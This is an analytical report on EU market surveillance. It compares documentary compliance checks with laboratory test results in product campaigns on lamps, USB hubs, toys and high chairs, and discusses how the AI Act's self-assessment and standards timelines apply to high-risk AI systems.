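# Documentary compliance and actual safety in the market surveillance of AI products

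## How products are certified and then checked on the market

Market surveillance is the checking of products already on sale, backed by the power to order companies to correct, withdraw or recall faulty ones. In the European Union, each member state gives this job to one or more public bodies, called market surveillance authorities. For most products, they are the first officials to check anything. Before the sale, the maker assesses the product, compiles a file of evidence, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it, not an official approval, although it is easily mistaken for one.

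An official who checks only the papers would pass a plug-in lighting chain if the box carries the CE mark and the importer can produce a signed declaration. But when a laboratory technician pulls on the cable with the force the relevant standard prescribes, the cable may slide out of the plug and leave a live conductor within reach of a finger.

How often that happens, and how much testing authorities can realistically do to catch it, matters for more than festive lights. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same system of maker-written files, declarations and CE marks to software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors read scans. Whether the gap between certified and actual safety is wider for such software than for a plug is a separate and harder question.

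### From the legal requirement to the shop

The law first sets general requirements. For example, the Low Voltage Directive, which covers lighting chains that run on mains voltage, requires that electrical equipment not endanger people, domestic animals or property when properly installed, maintained and used. The directive gives no minimum wire thickness.

Details of that kind are in technical documents called harmonised standards. If a maker follows one, the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Engineers and other experts write these standards in the committees of private bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The presumption begins when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Using a standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't must show in some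 other way that the product meets the law, which is usually more work.

The next step is conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that the product meets the legal requirements. The maker of a lighting chain does this alone. For products that lawmakers consider riskier, such as gas boilers and many medical devices, a notified body must take part. This is an outside organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a state has authorised to assess certain products before sale. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

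The designs, the risk analysis and the test reports go into the technical documentation. On the strength of that file the maker signs the declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product, and applies the CE mark. If the maker is outside the EU, a firm inside it has to stand behind the papers: an importer, an appointed representative or, failing those, the warehouse company that packs and ships the goods. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance, obliges this firm to verify that the declaration and the technical documentation exist, to keep the declaration ready for the authorities and to make sure they can get the file on request. (Verifying that a file exists is a much smaller job than verifying that it is right.)

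| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committees at CEN and CENELEC | Makers, test laboratories, notified bodies |
| Test report | The maker's own laboratory, or one it hires | The maker; a notified body if one takes part; an authority that asks |
| Technical documentation | The maker | A notified body if one takes part; an authority that asks |
| Declaration of conformity | The maker, who signs it | Importers, customs officers, authorities |
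| CE mark, names and addresses | The maker and the importer | Anyone holding the product |
| Instructions and warnings | The maker | The user |

No notified body takes part in certifying a lighting chain. Quite possibly, nobody outside the companies selling the chain ever opens its technical file unless an authority asks for it.

### Complete papers, conformity and safety

A product can have complete documentation, conform to a standard or be safe in use without meeting the other two conditions.

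Suppose the maker sent a good sample to the laboratory in spring and switched to a thinner cable in autumn. The test report is genuine and the file is complete, but they describe a different chain from the one in the shop, which fails the standard. A chain can also pass every test in the standard and still hurt someone, because standards cover the hazards their authors knew about, and people may use the chain in a way the committee never considered. The reverse case is common. A soundly built chain may come in a box that lacks the importer's postal address. This is formal non-compliance, a fault in markings, documents or instructions, whether or not the product is dangerous.

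The legal vocabulary makes it easy to confuse documentary failures with safety failures. In the European Union's market surveillance law, "non-compliance" covers any failure to meet a requirement, whether a missing address or an exposed live conductor. A "product presenting a risk" is a narrower category, limited to products that could cause more harm than is reasonable under normal or foreseeable use. When an authority reports that half of a product group was non-compliant, readers therefore need a breakdown to know whether many of the products were dangerous or just badly labelled.

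### What inspectors do

A documentary check is an inspection of markings, declarations, instructions and technical files, without testing the product. Once the papers arrive, the inspector can do it at a desk. The inspector looks for the CE mark, the names and addresses, and the warnings, then checks that the declaration is signed, covers the right model and cites the right laws. A more thorough inspector also asks for the technical file and reads the test reports, checking whether the laboratory is accredited, the photographs show the same plug as the product, and the standard is still current.

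A product test measures how the product itself performs against a stated requirement. For the lighting chain, the authority buys or seizes samples and sends them to a laboratory, where technicians pull on the cable, measure the conductors, and put a high voltage across the insulation. Testing requires equipment and trained staff, and it destroys some of the samples.

EU law makes document checks the default. Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to carry out documentary checks and, "where appropriate, physical and laboratory checks based on adequate samples". They must also take due account of test reports and certificates from accredited bodies. This is reasonable, since repeating every test would waste money that could go to products nobody has tested. But it also gives weight to the spring test report in the example above, which accurately describes a chain that is no longer on sale.

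Two rates measure how well the documentary check predicts test results. The detection rate is the share of failing products that the check had flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of passing products that it had flagged.

A paper check's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately. In an invented example, 30 of 100 lighting chains fail in the laboratory, and the inspector's paper check flags 12 of those 30, a detection rate of 40%. If it also flags 28 of the 70 good chains, the false-alarm rate is 40% too. Then 12 of the 40 flagged chains are bad, or 30%, the same share as among all 100, so the inspector could have done as well by picking chains to test at random. If the check flags only 7 of the good chains, 12 of the 19 flagged chains are bad, or 63%, and the papers are a useful guide to what to test. In both cases the check misses 18 bad chains.

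How inspectors choose products also affects the figures. Regulation 2019/1020 directs authorities to follow a risk-based approach that considers known hazards, a company's past record and complaints. Risk-based sampling, which selects products suspected of being faulty, is a sensible way to find dangerous goods, but the share that fails is a poor guide to the whole market because it reveals little about products nobody suspected. If inspectors pick chains partly because the labels look wrong, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, since that selection fills the sample with bad labels.

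The United States divides the work differently from product to product. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road safety agency later buys and tests some of them. Makers of children's products must have them tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, and then issue the certificate themselves. Since 2015 the commission has treated thin wire, weak strain relief or missing overcurrent protection in festive lights as a substantial hazard, which lets it act against products on sale without approving any of them first. The main contrast with Europe is in medical devices, many of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, clears or approves before sale, whereas the EU leaves that review to notified bodies. FDA reviewers mostly read evidence that the maker has supplied, and clearance does not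 usually mean that an official has tested the device.

### Which AI makers assess their own systems

The AI Act adopts nearly all of the European system, including the CE mark. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, for which it requires conformity assessment, documentation and monitoring. A system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's public guide, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for loans. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk under that annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside assessment.

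Makers assess nearly all Annex III systems themselves. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the only Annex III systems that currently involve outside assessment bodies are biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. Even a maker of biometric systems doesn't need a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements in full. The maker of a CV-sorting program, like the maker of a lighting chain, therefore assesses its own product. Under the act's "internal control" procedure, it confirms that its quality management system meets the rules, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that it developed the software as the documentation describes.

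AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Medical devices are in this group, and the Omnibus did not change that. A notified body that examines the file of a scan-reading program must therefore also examine the program's compliance with the AI Act, and if it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must run its own where appropriate. Notified bodies that already assess such products may assess the AI part for now, under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products whose own law already gives equal protection, so device makers' final duties are not yet settled.

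The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery law has its own. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from a French occupational safety organisation, points out that machinery law has none yet, though the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full.

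Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a maker skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the maker also applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. Whether a notified body must check the product therefore depends partly on which AI standards are available.

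An earlier step, deciding whether a product is high-risk, depends on the maker's own account. Under the Omnibus, an AI component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the provider (the act's word for the maker) determines that purpose. Components that only add convenience or improve performance fall outside, unless their failure would endanger someone. A maker whose product appears in Annex III can also conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The maker has to write that assessment down and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, and inspectors will want it first because the maker won't have prepared the documents required for high-risk systems.

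### What the AI file must contain

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The maker has to describe the system, its intended purpose, its versions and the hardware it runs on. It must also explain the design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the computing resources used, any pre-trained components, and where the training data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. The documentation must cover human oversight, cybersecurity, the risk management system and changes over the system's life. The maker must list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe the solutions it used instead. It must also include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

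The testing record is the most useful part of the file for an inspector. Annex IV requires the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also requires the system's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. The file for a lighting chain contains much less. If the maker filled in the record honestly, a competent reader would get a fair idea of where the system is weak.

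But the maker of an AI system picks the test data and the metrics, and argues in the same file that the metrics are suitable. The cable standard fixes the force, and the laboratory checks whether the cable moves, whereas Article 15 of the act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for an AI system, with no figure attached. An inspector who reads that a CV sorter agreed with human recruiters 91% of the time (again an invented figure) can check that the number is there and that someone signed the report, but can't tell from the file whether 91% is good enough or would hold for another employer's applicants. External validation, a test by people other than the maker on data the maker did not use, can settle this. The thin-cable problem also returns, because a maker can replace the model behind a product overnight, without a factory, and the file then describes the old model unless someone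 updates it.

The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", to supply simplified versions of the Annex IV elements on a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept. The form determines how much testing detail these companies still have to provide.

### Where the AI standards stand

Since Article 15 gives no figures, harmonised standards have to supply much of what an inspector could check a system against. The European Commission has ordered standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Each standard will have an annex matching its clauses to articles of the law. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies restates that systems following a standard are presumed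 to conform with Articles 9 to 15, so far as the standard covers them.

The standards are late. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the decision as exceptional.

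One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a policy database. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a practical framework for AI governance and for demonstrating conformity. It may well be, but it covers how a company organises its work. Quality management falls under Article 17 of the act, which is separate from the articles on what the system itself must achieve. A maker can follow EN 18286 in full and still have no agreed figure for how often its product may be wrong.

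The standards closer to the product are still drafts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision systems as under development. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the risk management draft was ready in December 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as the closing date of that draft's public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and outsiders comment. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*.

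EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards may take. Its enquiry closed at the beginning of 2026, and it took legal effect in mid-October, about nine months later. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take legal effect in spring 2027. This estimate rests on a single case, and quality management was probably easier to agree on than accuracy or robustness.

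The role of private bodies in writing these standards is also disputed, because the standards fill in the content of a public law. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was not transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. However, it urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's own proposals for the standards system, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October, aim for more speed and a larger role for smaller companies, but more speed will sometimes conflict with more openness.

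### When the rules start to apply

In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing the missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III systems and by twelve months for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular AI practices |
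| 2 August 2026 | The act's general start date, without the high-risk requirements |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III (recruitment, credit, exams, biometrics and others) |
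| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices; matching rules for machinery by the same date |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, puts the act's full effect in 2028. For systems already on sale, it may come later or never. Under the Omnibus, a maker that has lawfully sold a single unit of a type and model before the relevant date may go on selling others of that type without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that launches in November 2027 could remain exempt from those requirements for years. Software seldom stays unchanged for long, so much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant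 change of design.

Until December 2027, no maker has to produce an AI Act file for a high-risk system, and inspectors have no such files to compare with test results. Evidence on the detection rate of document checks therefore has to come from products such as lighting chains, where authorities have had years to read the documents and have the same goods tested in a laboratory.

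## Campaigns that checked the papers and tested the same products

Some of the best evidence comes from tests for radio interference. EU law requires electrical equipment to have electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), meaning that it must not disturb other devices too much and must tolerate a normal amount of disturbance itself. A lamp that breaks this rule may light a room well but make a nearby radio crackle. In October 2004, 16 national authorities began their first joint EMC campaign, on energy-saving lamps. They cooperate in a group called EMC ADCO, which has run a new campaign every year or two since.

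The reports on at least eight of the later campaigns include a table that groups the products by the state of their declaration of conformity and gives the number in each group that passed a laboratory test. The tables show how many failing products checking the declaration would have flagged. EMC ADCO doesn't calculate detection or false-alarm rates or combine its campaigns, so the rates and pooled figures below are this report's own calculations from its tables.

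### How a campaign works

The LED lighting campaign of 2019–20 followed the usual design. According to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020), authorities in eleven countries picked 97 lamps, strips and panels for home use. They aimed for "quasi-random" sampling across all prices and origins, including online sellers. Because they didn't target suspect products, the results are a much better guide to the market than risk-based sampling would give, though the sample wasn't strictly random because it wasn't drawn from a list of every lamp on sale. The authorities logged their choices in a shared database so that two countries would not buy the same model, and each paid for its own samples and tests.

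Every authority had to ask for the declaration. Inspectors checked that it cited the right law, identified the product and the maker, gave dated references to the standards, and was signed and dated. Authorities could choose whether to ask for the full technical documentation.

Laboratories then measured how much electrical noise each lamp fed back into the mains wiring and how much it radiated into the air. They compared the readings with the limits in the harmonised standard that the maker had cited in the declaration, or in the current standard if there was no declaration. So in most cases they tested whether the product met the standard its maker claimed it met. The laboratories made no allowance for measurement uncertainty, so some of the failures may be marginal.

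### Lamps and USB hubs

For the 97 LED products, the results were as follows.

| Declaration | Products | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| Incorrect | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 14 | 8 |

Thirty-five products had a missing or incorrect declaration. Using that as a flag would have caught 10 of the 24 products that failed testing, a detection rate of 42%, and wrongly flagged 25 of the 73 that passed, a false-alarm rate of 34%. An inspector who picked 35 products at random would have found between eight and nine of the failing ones on average, so checking the declarations found only one or two more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

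Incorrect declarations did not help predict which products would fail testing. Eleven of the 13 products that had them passed, a slightly higher rate than among products whose declaration was in order. Only missing declarations helped predict the results, and only slightly.

A campaign on USB hubs, the small boxes that turn one computer port into several, gave a very different result two years later. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) covers 78 hubs, and declarations were checked for 77. Of the 44 hubs with a correct declaration, 37 passed testing, compared with 6 of the 20 with an incorrect one and 5 of the 13 with none. Flagging hubs with an incorrect or missing declaration would have caught 22 of the 29 that failed (76%), along with 11 of the 48 that passed (23%). Testing only those 33 hubs would have found the 22 failures with less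 than half the laboratory work. The same policy for lamps would have required 35 tests and missed 14 of the 24 failures.

The campaign data don't explain why paperwork was a good guide to test results for hubs but not for lamps. One plausible explanation is that hub sellers either do the conformity work properly or skip both the testing and the paperwork, so missing paperwork suggests missing testing. For lamps, a faulty declaration may more often be a clerical error by a company whose product is fine. The hubs cost from €1.82 to €189.99, and the authorities found no correlation between price and compliance.

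Inspectors judged 20 hub declarations incorrect, but the itemised results (right law, right product, name and address, dated standards, signature) show only about a dozen faults. The other declarations may have had defects that the list omits, such as a missing date, or some authorities may not have recorded the details. Officials may also have marked a declaration as incorrect after seeing the hub fail, since a declaration that a product conforms is, in a sense, wrong if the product doesn't. If some officials did this, the 76% is too high, but EMC ADCO does not record which check came first or whether the person reading the papers knew the test result.

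A missing declaration isn't open to that doubt. If only missing declarations count, the check flags 8 of 29 failing hubs (28%) and 5 of 48 passing ones (10%). The check is still informative, but it would have left most of the failing hubs on sale.

### Four campaigns together

EMC ADCO's *Report on the 10th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2018) covers power-line adapters, which carry internet traffic through a home's electrical wiring. All 46 devices had a proper CE mark and a declaration, and inspectors found nothing wrong with 40 of the declarations. Yet only 9 of the 43 devices with a usable test result passed. Because nearly all the devices had their papers in order, inspectors could not use the papers to tell which ones would pass.

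The adapters are admittedly an awkward case, because they deliberately put signals on the mains wiring, which is one of the places where the limits apply. EMC ADCO also warned that the standard doesn't specify one of the test methods well enough, so laboratories might disagree.

All 62 microwave ovens in EMC ADCO's *Report on the 13th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021) had a correct CE mark, and most passed the tests. All four ovens without a declaration of conformity failed, but four of the five with an incorrect declaration passed.

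The last column below gives the number of failing products an inspector would have caught, on average, by flagging the same number of products at random.

| Products | Failing products flagged | Passing products flagged | Failing products flagged by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line devices (2018) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4.6 |
| LED lighting (2019–20) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25 of 73 (34%) | 8.7 |
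| Microwave ovens (2020–21) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1.7 |
| USB hubs (2021–22) | 22 of 29 (76%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 12.4 |
| All four | 42 of 98 (43%) | 41 of 181 (23%) | 27.4 |

(For every group except the lamps, the number of passes in the declaration table differs by one from the number given elsewhere in the same report. Nothing below depends on it.)

Across the four campaigns, the declaration check would have flagged 43% of failing products and 23% of passing ones. About 51% of the flagged products failed, against 29% of those not flagged. So a product with a bad or missing declaration is more likely to fail. But more than half of the failing products, 56 of 98, had a declaration in which the inspectors found no fault.

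The 43% detection rate shouldn't be applied to other products, because it depends heavily on the mix of products tested. Without the power-line devices it is 57%, and without the hubs it is 29%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 23% in both cases. Checking the papers caught roughly 15 more failing products than chance would have, and nearly ten of those were hubs.

Four other campaigns published the same table. Two of them, on laptop power supplies and solar inverters, are older and also covered technical documentation. A third returned to solar inverters in 2019 but tested only 12. Declarations were faulty for 6 of the 9 that failed and 1 of the 3 that passed, according to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 11th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020). The fourth, on induction hobs, had the worst result for paper checks in the series. According to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 8th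 Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2017), declarations were faulty for 1 of 15 failing hobs and 5 of 33 passing ones, so hobs with faulty declarations were, if anything, more likely to pass. Pooling all eight campaigns gives a detection rate of 47% (99 of 209) and a false-alarm rate of 27% (81 of 304), much the same as before.

The larger pool does show that a missing declaration is a more dependable warning than an incorrect one. Seven of the eight campaigns included products with no declaration, and in six of those seven, these products failed more often than products with a correct one. The exception was the campaign on hobs, where only two declarations were missing. Products with an incorrect declaration did worse than those with a correct one in only five of the eight campaigns.

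### Reading more than the declaration

A declaration is the least detailed document a maker has to produce, often a single page. A fairer trial of documentary checks would use the technical documentation, which contains the test reports. The two older campaigns did this on a small scale. In 2012–13, authorities requested the technical documentation for 47 of the 136 laptop power supplies in EMC ADCO's *Report on the 5th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*. In 2014, they requested it for 19 of the 55 solar inverters in EMC ADCO's *Report on the 6th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2014).

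| Technical documentation | Power supplies that failed | Solar inverters that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 of 19 | 4 of 12 |
| Incorrect | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Not supplied | 9 of 23 | 2 of 2 |

Across the two campaigns, 9 of the 31 products with a correct file failed (29%), compared with 37 of the 90 with a correct declaration (41%). A correct file therefore seems to be the better sign that a product will pass. But the numbers are small, and because the file check was optional, the authorities may have requested files for products that weren't typical. If missing and incorrect files both count as flags, the file check has a detection rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 46%. It catches more failing products than the declaration check, largely because it flags more than half of all products.

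An inspector can also widen the check by adding the CE mark and the names and addresses on the product. The reports don't compare this wider check with the test results, but their totals allow a rough estimate. Of the LED products, 73 passed the emissions test, 53 passed the whole administrative check and 39 passed both. So about 34 products that passed the emissions test had some fault in their papers or markings, as did about 10 of the 24 that failed it. The wider check therefore caught no more failing products than the declaration alone, and it raised the false-alarm rate from 34% to 47%. For the power-line devices, however, the same calculation suggests that the wider check would have flagged roughly 40 to 50% of the failing devices, compared with 15% for the declaration alone, and hardly any of the devices that passed.

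The shape and size of the CE mark, which inspectors can check with a ruler, can help predict whether a product will pass testing. All 136 laptop power supplies had the mark, but on 17 it was the wrong shape or too small. Only 5 of those 17 passed the emissions test, compared with 70 of the 119 with a proper mark.

### Files that showed compliance for products that failed

A 2008–09 campaign on radio equipment looked at the most troubling combination, good documentation for a bad product. R&TTE ADCO's *Report on the Third Joint Cross Border R&TTE Market Surveillance Campaign* (2009), from the sister group for radio and telecoms equipment, covers 259 products that 23 authorities chose themselves. About half were two-way radios, and the rest were 2.4 GHz devices such as wireless cameras and network equipment.

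The authorities found products that failed laboratory tests against a harmonised standard even though their technical documentation demonstrated compliance with it. This was true of 15 of the 33 products that failed the electrical safety tests (45%), 26 of the 64 that failed the radio spectrum tests (41%), and 11 products that failed the EMC tests. The true shares may be higher, because the authorities received only 133 of the 219 files they asked for.

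Even a careful inspector would have passed the products on the basis of those files, because the files didn't show the defect. The maker may have tested a better sample, or changed a component later, as in the lighting-chain example. The file may also have belonged to a different product, since the authorities had difficulty linking files and notified-body opinions to the items they had bought.

A strict check of the files would still have flagged many products that passed the tests. Only 33 of the 219 requested files arrived and contained everything the law required, so a strict check would have flagged the other 186 products. Only 93 products failed any test, and 17 went untested. Even if all 110 of these were among the 186, at least 76 products that passed had a missing or defective file, which is just over half of all the products that passed.

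In the campaign, 107 products carried a notified body's number, the sign that an outside assessor had taken part. The authorities concluded that the number appeared to be fraudulent on 12 of them. Of 60 products legally required to carry such a number, only 23 did.

### Campaigns since 2022

The series continued with household appliances bought in 2023, covered in the European Commission's *Report on the 15th joint cross-border EMC market surveillance campaign* (2024). The Czech part of that year's work was on kitchen appliances. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *CTIA inspected kitchen appliances* (2023) reports no violations among eight products, so there are no failing products from which to calculate a detection rate.

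In the newest results, which cover radio-controlled toys, most of the toys that failed laboratory tests also failed the paper check. The European Commission (2026) announced in June that 69 of 88 toys had failed in the laboratory: 36 of the 50 vehicles, all 16 boats and trains, 14 of the 16 walkie-talkies and smart toys, and three of the six toys that worked outside the 2.4 GHz band. Authorities also found fault with the warnings, markings or instructions of 61 toys. In total, 71 toys failed at least one of the two checks. *EU testing finds majority of radio controlled toys fail interference standards*, a report from the Nuremberg toy fair Spielwarenmesse, gives the same total.

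Of the toys, 69 failed the laboratory test, 61 failed the marking check and 71 failed at least one. If authorities made both checks on all 88 toys, 59 failed both. The marking check would then have flagged 59 of the 69 toys that failed the laboratory test (86%) and only 2 of the 19 that passed (11%), a better result than in any of the EMC campaigns. There is some doubt that all 88 toys had both checks, because the Commission gives the 61 toys as 63% of the sample, but 61 of 88 is 69%.

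Even so, 27 toys had no faults in their markings, and 10 of those, more than a third, failed in the laboratory. Nearly four-fifths of the toys were non-compliant, so a check that caught most of them still left many among the toys it cleared.

### How far the figures carry

A product that causes interference doesn't necessarily injure anyone, and most of these products never would. A missing declaration may predict radio noise better or worse than it predicts electric shocks, which are a matter for consumer-safety campaigns. The radio campaign came closest to measuring safety, and 38 of its 71 products passed. The authorities noted that most of the failures concerned general conditions in the low-voltage rules and posed no immediate risk.

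The samples are small. With 5 of 12 failing microwave ovens flagged, the true detection rate for ovens could be anywhere between about 15% and 70%, even if the sample had been random. The pooled rate has a narrower margin of error, but it averages over products that clearly differ.

A laboratory test also covers only what its standard requires. The standard for microwave ovens sets no limit on emissions between 2.4 and 2.5 GHz, the band that both the ovens and much Wi-Fi equipment use. Authorities nevertheless measured the emissions of 26 ovens in that band. At three metres, the average field was about 400 times as strong as the limit for neighbouring frequencies, and EMC ADCO asked the standards bodies to consider a limit for the band. An oven can therefore have its papers in order, pass every required measurement and still interrupt a video call over Wi-Fi.

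### The case for reading the papers first

Documentary checks are still useful, first because they take fewer resources than laboratory tests. In the radio group's first campaign, in 2002–03, 19 authorities checked 1,900 products for administrative requirements only. The third campaign included laboratory tests and covered only 259 products, even with four more authorities. EMC ADCO repeatedly notes that its campaigns take significant resources, on top of each authority's national work.

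National planning reflects the same constraint. RRT's *Įrenginių rinkos priežiūra 2022 m. / 2023 m* (2022), a presentation by Lithuania's communications regulator, set out plans to test 64 types of equipment in 2022 and carry out administrative checks on 119. By September 2023 the balance had reversed, with RRT (2023) reporting that so far that year it had tested 99 types in its own laboratory in Kaunas and checked the administrative requirements for 30. Authorities without their own laboratory may get some help from the EU testing facility for electromagnetic compatibility that the European Commission designated in March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (2025).

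Papers also identify who is responsible for a product, which a laboratory test can't do. More than a quarter of the LED products lacked the maker's address. This matters even when the lamp works, because an authority that wants a product off the market needs to know where to send the order. In 2009 the radio authorities made a related argument for the declaration, calling it "essential in focusing manufacturers on their responsibilities". In the same report, they also stressed the importance of laboratory tests alongside the administrative check.

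Finally, documents can help an authority decide what to test. Suppose it can afford 100 laboratory tests on a mix of products like the four groups above. It will find about 35 failing products if it chooses at random, and about 51 if it tests only products with a missing or incorrect declaration. Checking the declarations takes only some letters and an afternoon's reading. The gain is large for hubs (67 instead of 38) and slight for lamps (29 instead of 25), and the authority won't know whether a type of product is more like hubs or lamps until it has tested some items with correct declarations and some without.

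A paper check used in this way is a screening tool, and its mistakes are tolerable because a test follows. They become a problem when officials close a case because the papers are in order. EMC ADCO's ninth campaign, on e-cigarettes in 2017, was mainly a paper check with optional tests. EMC ADCO (2018) reported that authorities obtained declarations for 50 of 76 products and found 37 of those declarations correct. These figures give useful information about the sellers, but a correct declaration couldn't establish whether an e-cigarette caused interference.

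An authority that tested only products with bad papers would also, over time, lead sellers to fix the papers, which usually costs far less than fixing the product. The market can then look like the one for power-line adapters, where everyone had a declaration but about four in five products failed. Testing some products with clean papers as well, chosen without regard to suspicion, would guard against this, and it is the only way an authority can find out how much its paper check misses.

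## What targeted laboratory campaigns find

Most laboratory campaigns, unlike the one on LED lamps, use risk-based sampling, so their failure rates are high and easy to misread.

The EU's joint programme for consumer goods is called Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products (CASP). National authorities buy products in their own countries and send them to accredited laboratories, which follow a common testing plan. The authorities themselves check the warnings, markings and instructions. In the 2024 round, 41 authorities from 25 countries collected 656 products. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* gives these results:

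| Product | Tested | Failed a laboratory test | Failed a test or the check of markings and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby soothers | 81 | 20 (25%) | 25 (31%) |
| Soother holders | 64 | 46 (72%) | Not given separately |
| High chairs | 60 | 24 (40%) | 50 (83%) |
| Lighting chains | 87 | 42 (48%) | 48 (55%) |
| Small electric heaters | 80 | 43 (54%) | 50 (62%) |
| Disposable e-cigarettes | 57 | 18 (32%) | 38 (67%) |
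| Children's and toy bicycles | 47 | 40 (85%) | 47 (100%) |
| Slime toys | 180 | 47 (26%) | 71 (39%) |

The third column adds up to 280 failures. The Commission's total is 287, because it includes seven toy bicycles that passed the mechanical tests but had faults only in their warnings, markings or instructions.

Of the 42 lighting chains that failed, 29 failed the wiring clause. All 26 children's bicycles failed, nearly all of them on steering, brakes and the chain guard. Authorities judged 15 of the 26 to be a serious risk, which suggests that they all failed partly because the bicycles were very bad and partly because the standard is very strict.

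A pass also depends on which version of the standard applies. Laboratories tested 22 of the high chairs for harmful chemicals, and all of them passed, but three would have failed under the stricter limits of the next version.

The totals also show how well faulty markings predict a failed test. For slime toys, the European Commission counts 47 test failures and 50 toys with faulty labelling. Since 71 toys had one fault or the other, 26 had both. Checking labels would therefore have flagged 26 of the 47 failing toys (55%) and 24 of the 133 that passed (18%). All but one of the failures were due to boron, which inspectors cannot see. By the same calculation, faulty markings would have flagged 20 of the 43 failing heaters and at least 35 of the 42 failing lighting chains. In a separate campaign on cheap electronics, reported in the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous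 substances*, they would have flagged 36 of the 86 failing products. These shares vary about as widely as those for declarations in the radio-interference campaigns.

### Non-compliant high chairs that passed the tests

The high chairs show the opposite error. Fifty of the 60 were non-compliant, but 26 of those 50 had passed every laboratory test and failed only on markings or instructions. Authorities rated 11 chairs a serious risk and one a high risk. Overall, 83% of the chairs were non-compliant, 40% failed a laboratory test and 18% posed a serious risk.

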